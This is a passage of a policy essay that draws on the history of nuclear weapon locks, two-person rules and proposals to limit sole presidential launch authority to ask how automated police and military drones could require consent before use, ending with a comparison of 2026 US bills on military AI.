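Some of the early locks split the code between two people. With the first electrical version, two custodians connected a decoder to the weapon and each entered the two digits he knew. The switch then took between thirty seconds and two and a half minutes to open.

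Splitting a code's digits between two custodians is much weaker than Shamir's secret sharing, in which one share reveals nothing about the secret. Someone who knows none of the digits in a four-digit code faces 10,000 possibilities, but a custodian who knows two faces only 100. At two and a half minutes per attempt, he could try them all in a little over four hours. Longer codes and a limit on attempts fix most of this weakness. Suppose, for illustration, that a lock allows five attempts. A dishonest custodian with half of a four-digit code would have a one in 20 chance of opening it. With half of a twelve-digit code, he would face a million possibilities and have a one in 200,000 chance.

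### What outsiders know about the inside

A Los Alamos memo from January 1961 describes the basic principle of a permissive action link. A small decoder was buried deep in the weapon, with a cable running to a connector that the crew could reach. The decoder interrupted the circuits that arm the bomb until it received the right signal. Because it was so deep inside, anyone who wanted to bypass it would have had to take the bomb apart and put it back together. According to Bellovin, some early devices carried false markings to mislead people who didn't have the manual.

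The Department of Defense has also officially acknowledged the existence of a tamper response. Its *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) distinguishes between command disablement, in which a crew deliberately ruins critical parts of its own weapon, and active protection, which may detect tampering and disable those parts automatically. It claims only that the PAL, a coded lock, will "delay" a deliberate unauthorised act, not that it will prevent one.

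Almost everything beyond this is inference. Bellovin, a computer scientist who has never held a security clearance, suggests that the first PALs used rotors like those in wartime cipher machines to break the high-voltage path to the detonators. Newer ones contain a microprocessor, and he thinks they may also store part of the firing sequence encrypted. He calls these ideas hypotheses and says he still knows nothing definite about how PALs work. He also reports that nobody appears able to bypass Category F, but the evidence that could confirm this is secret. Secrecy would not be enough for a drone lock, because a legislature or court that relies on the lock needs its own experts to be able to inspect it.

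Bellovin draws a general rule from permissive action links: find the one path that every use must take and block it. In a nuclear weapon, that path is the detonation of the explosives around the core. For physical reasons, these must go off with extreme precision, so a thief who cuts out the lock and wires up a battery gets no nuclear explosion.

### Two people, two keys

A separate set of rules governs the people who would launch a nuclear weapon. An American crew for the Minuteman, a missile kept in underground silos, has two officers in a buried control centre. They keep sealed codes in a safe with two locks, and each officer can open only one lock. When a launch order arrives, they compare its code with the sealed codes. If they agree that the order is genuine, they turn their keys together, and the keyholes are too far apart for one person to reach both.

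A second crew elsewhere must do the same. *Right of Launch* (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, 2020) describes this as a vote in which ten people control a squadron of fifty missiles and two votes are enough to launch. This amounts to a 2-of-5 quorum of crews, which protects well against one mad crew but barely against an order from the top. To stop a launch, four of the five crews would have to hold back. If each crew independently had an even chance of refusing, the missiles would still launch 81 per cent of the time. A low launch threshold is sensible for a force that must be able to fire after an enemy has destroyed some of the control centres, but a drone force at home should need many people to approve an action and only a few to block it.

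The officers in these crews check whether an order is authentic. Nobody asks them to judge whether it is wise or gives them the information to do so. Blair and his co-authors estimate that a missile crew needs two to seven minutes to arm, target and fire, which leaves little time to reconsider.

Submarines went without PALs for decades. A submarine at sea is unlikely to be captured, has no foreign custodians aboard, and is hard to reach by radio. Bellovin notes that the very low frequencies that penetrate deep water carry about one bit a minute. Instead, the navy required both the captain and his deputy to accept the order as valid. Firing also required several keys held by different people, announcements over the ship's loudspeakers, and the participation of most of the crew. By 1997 the navy had also added a coded control.

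The older submarine procedure most closely resembles the human chain that automation removes. Dozens of sailors would have known about a launch and taken part in it, so a captain acting without authorization would have needed their cooperation. The procedure depends on a large crew and cannot work on an unmanned vessel.

The Soviet Union also preferred to rely on people rather than locks, and it declined the PAL technology that the United States offered in 1971. Bellovin describes three-party control by the military, the KGB and a political officer. The three had good reason to watch one another, but they all answered to the same Communist Party leadership. The arrangement therefore protected the leaders from the army without giving anyone a veto over the leaders' decisions.

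### Twenty-five years of reluctance

Locks were installed slowly after Kennedy's order. The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the work the government's highest priority nine months later, which suggests that it had been lagging. In 1974, during an armed dispute between two NATO members, presumably Greece and Turkey, the US defense secretary learned that many tactical weapons still had no PALs and that some local commanders wanted to get hold of the weapons. Equipping the rest took two more years. In 1981 about half of the American weapons in Europe still had mechanical combination locks, and some of those locks were in use as late as 1987.

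According to Bellovin, locks won the generals over because they could place locked weapons closer to the front without fearing that the Soviets would capture and use them. When the administration resumed sending weapons to NATO forces, Deputy Defense Secretary Roswell Gilpatric told Congressman Chet Holifield that one condition was top priority for permissive links, starting with the Jupiters. Locks therefore made it easier to spread nuclear weapons. A lock on police drones might have the same effect, since a legislature may well pay for a locked fleet even if it would never vote for an unlocked one.

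Some officers resented the hardware for a long time. Stevens, who worked on weapon safety at Sandia for three decades, writes that they believed civilians had forced it on them, and he recalls hostility from officers he later dealt with.

### Were the Minuteman codes all zeros?

The best-known story about nuclear locks is about Minuteman missiles in the United States, which Kennedy's order, NSAM-160, did not cover because it applied only to weapons assigned to NATO. These missiles had a separate coded control that unlocked the missile rather than the warhead. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, claimed that the Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, had set this code to eight zeros and told every crew. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004), Blair recalls that Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, had believed the locks were working. When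 Blair told him about the code, he recalls, McNamara was outraged and demanded to know who had authorised it.

Ten years later the House Armed Services Committee asked whether this was true. The military replied that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable a MM ICBM", according to correspondence seen by Foreign Policy and reported in Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

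Blair (2015) responded by citing the missile's technical manual, which, as revised in June 1973, states that the eight code switches "will be set at 00000000" under normal conditions. The launch checklist tells a crew member to turn the enabling switch, with no step for entering a different code first. The March 1978 revision includes that step. Blair also quotes the Strategic Air Command's declassified history of 1977, which says the command needed to end the control centres' "independent launch capability" by removing the enabling code from them. The code would then arrive with the launch order.

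The manual shows that the switches were normally set to zero. The evidence that they stayed there during a launch is the missing step and the memory of Blair and, he says, thousands of other crew members. In its denial, at least in the sentence that Blair and the press quote, the Air Force does not say what the code was instead. But the zeros matter less than where the code was kept, which the official history gives as inside the control centre until 1977. Even a secret random number would not have worked as a lock if the crew could read it there.

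Wiesner had foreseen this in his 1962 memo. He pointed out that any level of command could hold the combination, including the American officer guarding the weapon, and that giving it to that officer would restore the degree of control that existed before the locks. He meant this to reassure people worried about readiness.

The 1977 change followed from the Strategic Air Command's plan to save money by using fewer crews. The remaining crews would be on duty more often, so the command decided to let one officer sleep while the other kept watch. Blair says crews had long been doing this anyway, against the two-person rule. Official permission meant one officer would be awake alone with the controls, so the command took the code away, adding a technical lock to make up for the human check it was about to remove. Armies that replace soldiers with drones are removing far more human checks, and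 so far nobody has made them add such locks.

### Always and never

Nuclear planners want weapons that always work when a proper order comes and never work otherwise. These demands conflict because every barrier against misuse is another part that can fail in wartime. Stevens describes safety devices and use controls, in engineering terms, as open switches in the arming circuit. A safety switch should close as late as possible, after the weapon is irrevocably on its way, while a use-control switch should close soon after a valid order so that the force is ready.

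Readiness tended to take priority over safety, as it did with the B61-5 bomb. The bomb had a safety device that needed a special electrical signal, which the ageing F-4 aircraft that carried it for NATO could not send in flight. Stevens argued that the ground crew should send the signal when they entered the PAL code. The Air Force instead bypassed the device when loading the bombs, so the aircraft stood on alert with one of the two protections against accidental detonation switched off. Blair (2014), reviewing Eric Schlosser's history of nuclear accidents, agrees with Schlosser that the wish to keep weapons ready for use overrode concern for their safety.

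The PAL is often already unlocked by the time a weapon is ready to fire. Blair and his co-authors explain that crews unlock it on silo and submarine missiles before fitting the warheads, and from then on other codes and procedures must prevent unauthorized use.

Planners measure the "always" side with regular tests, from transmitting a message to releasing a weapon. But the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* finds that the military calculates the reliability of the weapons separately from the chance that crews will carry out an order, so nobody knows the overall probability. The "never" side is even harder to measure because, although no weapon with a PAL has ever exploded without authority, guards, procedures and luck may have contributed as much as the PALs.

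A president can send a selective code that unlocks only certain missiles for certain targets. Blair and his co-authors fear that a president who expects to lose contact with crews during a war would instead send the universal code, which allows them to fire everything they have. That code doesn't expire. To cancel it, the National Security Agency must issue new codes, and couriers must carry them to every base and submarine. This often takes a full day for the silos, and some submarines need weeks to reach port. An authorization token with an end time would expire without this process.

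### Who holds the number

Before coded controls were installed on the bombers and missiles, the head of the Strategic Air Command could in practice have started a nuclear war. One general who served under Thomas Power, its commander from 1957 to 1964, later said he used to worry that Power "was not stable". Coded locks took that option away from commanders and gave the president firmer control of the arsenal. A 1961 State Department memo had already suggested that such a device, taken to its logical conclusion, might let the president himself control the final arming of the weapons, and that this would appeal to people concerned about civilian control of the military.

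So the PAL strengthened the president's control and did nothing to limit it. According to F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button*, the codes for today's Minuteman missiles come from the National Security Agency and Strategic Command. Both are part of the executive branch, which the president heads. Jacobson (2018) notes in *Q&A* that no Cabinet member can curb a president's order to launch.

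A lock meant to stop the president from using a weapon would need its code held outside the chain of command. It would also have to withstand a ruler who has the weapon's drawings, its engineers and as much time as he likes, whereas a thief has a few hours and no drawings. When a modern PAL disables its weapon, the weapon has to be rebuilt at the assembly plant, which is a serious obstacle for a terrorist but no obstacle for the government that owns the plant. Such a lock would also have to be adopted without the president's support. PALs had the support of the president and influential members of Congress, and they still took about twenty-five years to replace combination locks.

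### What would carry over to drones

The most useful nuclear safeguard to copy is keeping codes far from the weapon. Inspectors could test for this by cutting a drone unit off from all outside communication and seeing whether its staff can still arm the drones. Before 1977, two cooperating Minuteman crews would have failed such a test because they could have armed their missiles without outside help. Split knowledge can also be copied, in the stronger form that Shamir's secret-sharing scheme provides. So can selective codes, since a token can authorize forty specific drones just as a code can unlock one group of missiles.

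Tamper response could be simpler on a drone than on a warhead. If a chip erases its keys when someone opens the case, it leaves an unusable circuit board but no plutonium to secure. Because a false alarm would disable only one cheap machine, designers could make the sensors more sensitive.

A drone's gun is harder to lock than a nuclear warhead. A warhead needs precise timing to produce a nuclear explosion, but a rifle fires whenever something strikes the cartridge, so there is no single circuit a lock could control to prevent its use. The lock is better placed in the software that flies the drone and aims the gun. A soldier could still remove the rifle and fire it by hand, but the ruler would then depend on human soldiers again.

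Another difference is the number of devices that need codes. Couriers can carry secret codes to a few missile bases, but they could hardly carry them to a hundred thousand drones in police stations. Signed tokens avoid this problem because the drones store only a public key. Bellovin reports that engineers built a prototype PAL on this principle in the late 1980s, though the military never deployed it.

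The biggest difference between nuclear weapons and automated forces is how often they would be used. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so nobody has ever had to unlock a PAL for a real attack or approve nuclear strikes regularly. Police drones might fly every day, and the nuclear record doesn't show how well key-holders would judge the one request that matters after approving hundreds of routine ones.

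Nuclear weapons also stay in service for decades, which is why so many had to wait for a retrofit. Governments replace drones every few years, so each new model could have a better lock, but a government could also order the next model with no lock.

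## Requiring a second person's consent to a head of state's nuclear order

An American missile crew needs two officers to launch, but the president can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone else's consent, a power usually called sole authority. To exercise it, the president opens a laminated card, nicknamed the biscuit, and a duty officer in the Pentagon's command center reads out a sequence of letters. If the president gives the matching reply, the center sends the chosen attack option straight to the crews, as Blair and colleagues explain. The exchange verifies the president's identity, and no one taking part is responsible for approving the order.

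### What the defense secretary does

The US defense secretary does not have to agree to a president's nuclear order, though many people believe otherwise. Some members of Congress made this mistake in public after Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin was hospitalized and was slow to tell anyone, according to The Lawfare Podcast's *Nuclear Launch Authority in Myth and Reality, with Hans Kristensen*.

The historian Alex Wellerstein traces the belief that the secretary of defense must agree to a nuclear order to two defense laws, from 1958 and 1986, that describe a chain of command running through the secretary. Wellerstein (2019) points out in *NC3 Decision Making* that the 1986 law also lets the president direct otherwise. William Perry, a former defense secretary, has confirmed that the secretary mainly gives advice and that a determined president could go around him. The order can reach the forces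 through the head of Strategic Command or the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and perhaps by a direct line to a single commander. Wellerstein admits that these routes are unclear because the procedures are secret, but he concludes that the secretary's assent is "inessential".

No statute expressly gives the president sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, President Truman ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his explicit permission, and a 1948 policy paper made that the rule. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 covers only the transfer of weapons from civilian to military custody. Truman's officials worried that generals would be too eager to use the bomb and saw a single civilian decision-maker as a safeguard, but nobody added a check on the president's own decision.

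The remaining check is disobedience. General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, said in November 2017 that he would offer the president alternatives to an illegal strike (Insinna 2017, *Head of US nuke operations would push back on illegal launch order*). Wellerstein interprets a Senate hearing that month as showing that the military had no formal procedure for a president who insisted. He asks people who trust this unwritten veto why they don't want it written down.

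An unwritten veto is also hard to verify. In April 2026 Larry Johnson, a former CIA officer, claimed that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs had stopped President Trump from using the nuclear codes during a meeting on Iran. The chairman has no formal power to do this. The White House called his claim false, and nobody has corroborated it, according to IBTimes UK's *Who Controls the Nuclear Codes?* (2026).

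### Schlesinger's instruction of 1974

The best-known informal check on a president's nuclear orders dates from Richard Nixon's last weeks in office, when he was drinking heavily and sleeping badly. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told the military not to act on White House orders, especially nuclear ones, unless he or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger had cleared them. Blair (2020) treats this as fact in *Loose Cannons*, though he adds that he and his colleagues did not know about it at the time.

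The evidence for the story is mixed. In *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?* (2019), Davis, a former senior Pentagon official, cites a 1983 magazine article and Schlesinger's New York Times obituary, and writes that Schlesinger confirmed the story years later. But Schlesinger said in an oral history interview that he had only wanted to protect the proper chain of command against "hotheaded free-lancers" in the White House. Davis guesses that Schlesinger was being careful because he knew he had no constitutional authority to block Nixon, and that he expected any troubling order to come through the national security adviser. One difficulty is that Kissinger also held that post, so he would have been checking an order he had passed on himself.

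Schlesinger probably gave some such instruction, but it is much less certain that he meant it to stop a direct order from Nixon. No account describes an order that tested the instruction. Nixon could also have dismissed Schlesinger or called the command center himself. The duty officer would then have had to treat a genuine order as suspect because an absent official had told him to.

According to the same accounts, Schlesinger also drew up plans to deploy troops in Washington in case the succession did not go peacefully. He may have had good reasons, but an official who can quietly block the president's orders and put soldiers in the capital needs a check as well. An instruction like his would not stop a drone unless its software already required the secretary's approval.

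### Who would have to agree

Since the 1970s, reformers have tried to require someone else's consent to a president's nuclear order, though none of the proposals described here is in force. In 1972 Representative Ron Dellums introduced a measure requiring Congress to authorize any first use of nuclear weapons, meaning use before anyone else has used them. In 1975 Jeremy Stone, who headed the Federation of American Scientists, proposed requiring the consent of a committee of congressional leaders. More proposals followed Trump's election in 2016. Betts and Waxman (2017), in *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures*, proposed requiring the agreement of two Cabinet members, while Lisbeth Gronlund, David Wright and Steve Fetter of the Union of Concerned Scientists proposed requiring that of officials in the presidential line of succession. Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu proposed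 requiring authorization from Congress as a whole, most recently in the U.S. Senate's *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* (2025) and a matching House bill.

| Design | Who must agree | When |
|---|---|---|
| Stone (1975) | A majority of a committee of congressional leaders | First use |
| Betts and Waxman (2017) | Defense secretary and attorney general | First use, except under enemy attack |
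| Gronlund, Wright and Fetter (2018) | The next two people in the line of succession | Any use, unless nobody can reach them in time |
| Markey and Lieu (bills, 2025) | Congress, by declaring a war and expressly authorizing the strike | First use |

Stone's committee had fourteen seats, for the two party leaders in each chamber and the chair and senior opposition member of five committees. Each party held seven, so a majority of eight had to include somebody from the party opposed to the president. The arrangement is clever, but the president may need only one vote from that party. Suppose that all seven members of the president's party would approve any order, and that each of the other seven would independently approve an abusive order 20 per cent of the time, the illustrative figure from the earlier quorum example. The president would get an eighth signature 79 per cent of the time. Requiring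 ten signatures would reduce the president's chance of success to 15 per cent.

Wellerstein has the opposite worry. He finds even this committee unwieldy, thinks that just asking for its assent could cause an international crisis, and doubts that supporters of these congressional schemes expect Congress ever to say yes. He also cites an analysis of Stone's plan, which said that members of Congress are often more warlike than the president. Both problems could arise at home, where legislators' belligerence looks like the worse one, since a governing party may be as keen as its leader to clear a square of protesters. Leaks would matter less than they do with a nuclear strike, where they warn an enemy, because the approval rule is partly meant to warn the public of a request to send armed drones to a protest.

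Betts and Waxman propose that the defense secretary certify that the order really came from the president, and that the attorney general certify that it is legal. Either could name someone else to do it. They say this would secure the president's power as well as limit it, because officers who doubt an order might otherwise refuse a lawful one. Requiring both certifications would also make it harder for a hacker or a rogue aide to inject a false order, which is just as useful for a drone fleet.

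The rule's weakness is that the president appoints both officials and can dismiss them. In Seoul, the defense minister passed Yoon's orders down the chain of command, so he would have certified them if a rule had required it. The attorney general's certification of legality is better suited to force at home than to nuclear war, because attorneys general work more with domestic law than with targeting. Wellerstein doubts that a legality test would restrain nuclear orders much, because American planners already consider many kinds of nuclear strike lawful.

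Markey and Lieu's bill would forbid spending federal money on a first-use nuclear strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorized the strike. In an interview with Jacobson, Blair worried about a president turning to nuclear weapons years into a war. The words "expressly authorizes" address most of that worry, because a declaration of war alone would not be enough. But a broad authorization given at the start of a war could still be in force after the reasons for it no longer applied.

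Under the bill's exception, a strike no longer counts as first use once the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs confirm to the president that someone has carried out a nuclear strike on the United States, its territories or its allies. Wellerstein asks whether, under such schemes, a terrorist bomb or a single missile that failed in flight would give the president unlimited authority to launch. A domestic rule with an exception for armed attack would raise the same question about a single shot from a crowd, and a ruler could fake a gunshot far more easily than a nuclear explosion.

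The spending ban would not physically stop a launch either, because the crews' codes would still work. It would depend on officers who could cite the law when refusing an order. Betts and Waxman describe their own proposal the same way, hoping that a statute would put "insubordination on firm legal footing". Without such officers, the machines would have to check for the certificates themselves.

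Neither of the 2025 bills has advanced. WTFVote's *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* showed in May 2026 that Lieu's version had only been referred to committee, and PolicySoup's *S. 192 (119th) Bill Overview* showed Markey's still in committee in July. Markey also drafted an amendment to add the restriction to the defense bill for 2026 (U.S. Senate, 2025). Support has shrunk since 2019, when the bill had 82 co-sponsors in the House and 13 in the Senate. Common Dreams' *How to Get Mad King Trump's Tiny Fingers Off the Nuclear Button* counts 26 and 7 for the current versions and reports that no committee had held a hearing. Republicans control both chambers until January 2027, as Fakti's *Senate Democrats Seek to Halt Funding for War with Iran* (2026) notes, and bills not passed by then lapse. A separate bill, the Nuclear First-Strike Security Act, would require extra certification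 in some situations.

There has been no movement on this requirement, even though the war with Iran provided an occasion for it. On 30 October 2026, during that war, more than 200 civil society groups asked Congress to make clear that it did not authorize nuclear use in Iran, according to Common Dreams' *200+ Global Groups Implore Congress to Prevent Trump Nuclear Attack on Iran*. Trump had said two weeks earlier that he would not use nuclear weapons against Iran.

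### Russia and Israel

War on the Rocks reports that almost every nuclear state claims to have some kind of two-person rule and that many give a role to a defense minister or chief of staff, though the details are often unclear.

In Russia the president, the defense minister and the chief of the general staff each have a *cheget*, a briefcase for sending nuclear orders. An order is believed to require at least two of the three. Wellerstein bases this on a 2001 book and a later edited volume, and does not know whether the president must be one of the two. If not, the minister and the general could launch without the president. If so, the president needs the agreement of only one of two subordinates, both of whom he chose.

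Israel may require both the prime minister and the defense minister to agree to a nuclear order, though Wellerstein takes this from another scholar's paper and describes it only as recent information. When one politician holds both posts, as has often happened, another minister is said to take the second role. Whether or not the report is accurate, a drone law should provide for a substitute in the same way, because otherwise one person could fill both roles. China's rule, for example, is thought to require the agreement of the heads of two committees, and the same man headed both when Wellerstein wrote.

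Israel's reported rule is stricter in principle than Russia's. If each subordinate had an independent 20 per cent chance of approving an abusive order, a Russian president who needed approval from either of two subordinates would get it 36 per cent of the time, while an Israeli prime minister who needed it from one particular minister would get it 20 per cent of the time. But no public record shows a second official in either country refusing a nuclear order, so these cases can help in drafting similar rules but offer almost no evidence that the rules work.

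### The case for one decision-maker

The most familiar argument for sole authority is speed. Missiles can arrive within minutes, and a country that might lose its own missiles on the ground wants someone who can decide before the attack lands. Whitlark (2019), in *Should Presidential Command Over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations?*, adds that one person moves faster than the 535 members of Congress and keeps secrets better. The usual reply is that most of the designs do not restrict retaliation. Davis goes further and argues that even the response to a surprise nuclear attack could reasonably wait many hours. He would require an independent authority, such as the defense secretary or congressional leaders, to agree to first use unless Congress had already agreed to it.

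A delay of a few minutes rarely matters when a leader deploys forces at home. Yoon had wanted his troops moving before he declared martial law, so he had time to ask someone for consent. The exception is a sudden armed attack, such as gunmen entering a parliament. Human police can respond first, and approvers could sign a narrow token in advance that lets a few machines guard the doors, which is safer than a general emergency bypass.

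Whitlark puts the most weight on deterrence. If an adversary thinks that Congress will hesitate, it may doubt American threats, and allies who doubt them may build their own bombs. *The Danger of Tampering with America’s Nuclear Command and Control System* (2017) likewise credits the existing system with helping to deter nuclear use for more than seventy years. Wellerstein accepts that credibility matters, but he points out that PALs and two-person rules also complicate a launch, and that a good record so far is no reason to stop examining the system. Betts and Waxman would add that an order with clear legal backing is more likely to be obeyed.

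A government facing protesters is not trying to deter a nuclear rival, and its allies won't arm themselves if it hesitates. An armed militia might be bolder if it knew that the state's drones needed permission to act, but it would still face the army and police.

Another worry is that the approvers might not survive an attack. Gronlund, Wright and Fetter would let authority revert to the president alone if nobody could reach the other two within a reasonable time. This makes sense against a foreign missile attack, but in domestic use it would give a president a reason to cut off his approvers' phones. A domestic rule should pass a missing approver's vote to a deputy named beforehand, and never to the person making the request. Drones in a depot are also unlikely to be destroyed while the deputies are found, so there is little pressure to use them before they are lost.

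Some people think one person should make a decision this grave. Wellerstein compares this to Plato's claim that a ship needs one captain, which Plato used to justify dictatorship. He takes more seriously the practical objection that small groups may fall into groupthink, while members of large groups may each leave the responsibility to someone else. He wants research on group behavior to determine how many people should decide, but nobody has yet done that research for nuclear orders or for drones.

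Of the objections, only the constitutional one applies almost unchanged to domestic force. The president is commander-in-chief, and a statute that makes his order depend on someone else's consent arguably takes away part of that command. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* also lists keeping the decision out of military hands as an advantage of sole authority. Wellerstein answers that the Constitution does not mention nuclear weapons, that it divides the war powers between president and Congress, and that civilian control could just as well mean control by two civilians. He quotes the political scientist Paul Bracken, who wrote that the weapons "belong to the state, not to the individual in office". Betts and Waxman defend their certificates as a way to carry out the president's commands properly, and would prefer the executive to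 adopt them voluntarily.

The courts have mostly avoided the question, as Whitlark observes, and presidents have often found ways around Congress. The current administration has responded to recent defense statutes by denying that Congress can limit its power, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*. Backers of the nuclear bills can at least cite Congress's power to declare war, on which Markey's bill relies throughout. Sending drones to clear a square is not a war, so a law on domestic force would have to rest on another congressional power.

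## Approval by the legislature

Congress has powers better suited to governing the use of force at home than its power to declare war. The Constitution lets it decide when the president may call out the militia to enforce the laws and suppress insurrections, and make rules for the armed forces. So far, Congress has used these powers mainly to give the president discretion.

### Troops in American cities

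The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the federal armed forces to enforce the law unless the Constitution or an act of Congress expressly allows it. The maximum penalty is two years in prison, but the Justice Department, which answers to the president, would have to bring the case. The act does not cover National Guard troops under a governor's command.

Automation may open a gap in these rules. A separate statute lets the defense secretary lend equipment to the police, and a companion provision forbids direct participation "by a member" of the armed forces in searches, seizures and arrests. If police officers borrowed a military drone and activated it themselves, arguably no member of the armed forces would be taking part.

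The Insurrection Act is the biggest exception to the Posse Comitatus Act. It lets a state ask for federal troops, as California's governor did during the 1992 Los Angeles riots. The president can also send them against a state's wishes if he considers that a rebellion or unlawful obstruction makes it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts. He must issue a proclamation ordering the insurgents to disperse, but he does not need the consent of Congress, and the act sets no time limit on the deployment.

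Under the Militia Act of 1792, a president who called in militia from other states to enforce federal law while Congress was away could keep them only until 30 days after its next session began. In 2024 a group convened by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, proposed that a deployment should end after 30 days at most unless Congress renewed it. Senator Richard Blumenthal's bills of 2020 and 2025 would allow a week or two. None of these proposals has become law. A time limit would help against a long occupation of a city, but a president could still act without Congress's approval for the first week, and Yoon's attempt to impose martial law in Seoul lasted six hours.

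Germany's parliament can stop a deployment earlier. The constitution allows the government to use soldiers against organised armed insurgents if the police cannot cope and there is an imminent danger to the state's existence or its democratic order. The government must withdraw them if either the Bundestag or the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, demands it, and nobody has to sign the demand into law. But the government can send the soldiers in without prior approval, and a chamber must be able to meet to demand their withdrawal. For armed missions abroad, the Bundestag must normally consent before the troops leave. Germany appears never to have used soldiers against insurgents under the domestic provision, so nobody knows how quickly a government would obey a demand to withdraw them.

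### The Gillibrand bill

Nobody wrote these laws with autonomous machines in mind. Several bills introduced in 2026 deal with such machines. The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on 2 June, gives Congress the largest role. She had no co-sponsors at that point and planned to offer parts of it as amendments to the annual defense bill, according to Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026).

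The bill would require the Defense Department to designate certain uses of AI as "high-consequence", including autonomous weapons, support for lethal targeting and some analysis of people inside the United States. Before any of these went into operation, an official ranking no lower than an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would have to confirm in writing that testing, legal review, record-keeping and shut-off procedures were in place. The bill would require one official's signature, whereas Directive 3000.09 requires three.

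The secretary would then have to notify Congress's armed services committees at least 15 days before the deployment, or within 48 hours afterwards if he found extraordinary circumstances affecting national security. The deployment could go ahead even if the committees did not reply. The duty also applies only to the first operational deployment of each category of application. If the department had already reported a category of armed drone flying overseas, it could argue that bringing the same drones to Washington needed no new notice.

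Congress would vote on only some weapons. According to the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026 Section-by-Section Analysis* from the Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, the bill would generally ban deploying autonomous weapon systems, with exceptions for cybersecurity, force protection, local defense such as shooting down missiles, and non-lethal force. To field any other autonomous weapon, the secretary would have to petition Congress, which could allow it by enacting a joint resolution of approval, passed by both chambers and sent to the president like any other bill. PolicyRisk, a website that summarises legislation, describes a fast track: introduction within 30 days, committee action within 20, ten hours of Senate debate and no amendments.

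The permission would last three years. PolicyRisk adds that the secretary could renew it, which the senator's analysis does not mention. If the secretary can, Congress might never vote on it again. Even without renewal, three years always spans at least one congressional election. A resolution enacted in June 2027 would last until June 2030, well into the term of a president who takes office in January 2029.

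Suppose a president wants to use machines to clear protesters from a square in Washington. If the machines carry tear gas or rubber bullets, which governments normally use on crowds, Congress does not vote because the bill exempts non-lethal force. Guns would not necessarily require a vote either. The bill treats a weapon as semi-autonomous if it engages only single targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, and the president's lawyers could argue that a crowd is such a group. One operator could then select the crowd as a target without a vote in Congress. If the drones belonged to the police or the Department of Homeland Security, the bill would not apply at all. Congress votes only on lethal, fully autonomous military weapons outside the exceptions, and even then it votes on whether to approve the weapon, not on whether to use it in the square.

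The official's written approval adds little here because the official works for the president. Roberto González, an anthropologist who studies military technology, made a related complaint in Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI*, asking why anyone would pass such a law when Under Secretary Emil Michael, a strong advocate of military AI, could approve the most dangerous uses.

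### The texts in the defense bill

The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced six days later, has had more success. The bill would make it official policy to "maximize" the use of autonomy and AI, subject to human oversight. The under secretary for research and engineering would review each weapon before prototyping and, after consulting the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, again before fielding. The vice chairman's consent would not be required, so on paper this review has fewer approvers than the directive's. Each verification would be valid for three years.

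One clause does cover domestic use, requiring the secretary to get a warrant based on probable cause before using autonomy or AI to monitor, track, profile or target anyone reasonably believed to be in the United States. This appears to ban sending autonomous drones after protesters without a warrant, but it does not apply where another statute provides otherwise, and it exempts activities that follow "applicable provisions of law". A president who invoked another statute, the Insurrection Act, could at least argue that the ban no longer applied.

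Another clause gives Congress a real role. The secretary could exempt a weapon that no human continuously monitors if he found it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives, notified the four congressional defense committees, and received no objection from any of them within 30 days. This committee veto is probably unconstitutional. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let one chamber cancel an executive decision, because Congress can change legal rights only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president. A committee has even less claim to such a power, so a president could treat its objection as non-binding.

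The Senate Armed Services Committee, with its Republican majority's agreement, put much of the Coons and Reed text into its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the directive's review process into law and require a way for operators to intervene, records of how a system chose its targets, and a database of failures and near misses. The Pentagon's testing office would check that systems work as expected, although the administration has proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds. The draft also includes the limit on tracking and targeting people in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026).

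Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House committee text would instead have the Pentagon extend Directive 3000.09 to software that plans operations or recommends targets. In July 2026 Representatives Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs introduced a bipartisan bill, the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* says it would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon. For five years commanders would also have to confirm AI-generated targets with a source other than AI. The bill is the only one of these texts whose main check applies at the moment of killing, but because of the word "or", oversight by one person who never approves anything would be enough.

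| Text | What it mainly controls | Role for Congress | Gap for use against citizens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gillibrand bill | Fielding of high-consequence AI and autonomous weapons | Notice, and a vote on weapons outside the exceptions | Non-lethal and semi-autonomous force needs no vote |
| Coons and Reed bill | Design, testing and human judgment | 30 days to object to some exemptions | Limits on targeting people at home give way to other laws |
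| House defense bill | Planning and targeting software | None for individual operations | Relies on a directive the Pentagon writes |
| Beyer, Barrett and Jacobs bill | Each intentionally lethal use | None for individual operations | One human can satisfy it, and non-lethal force is outside it |

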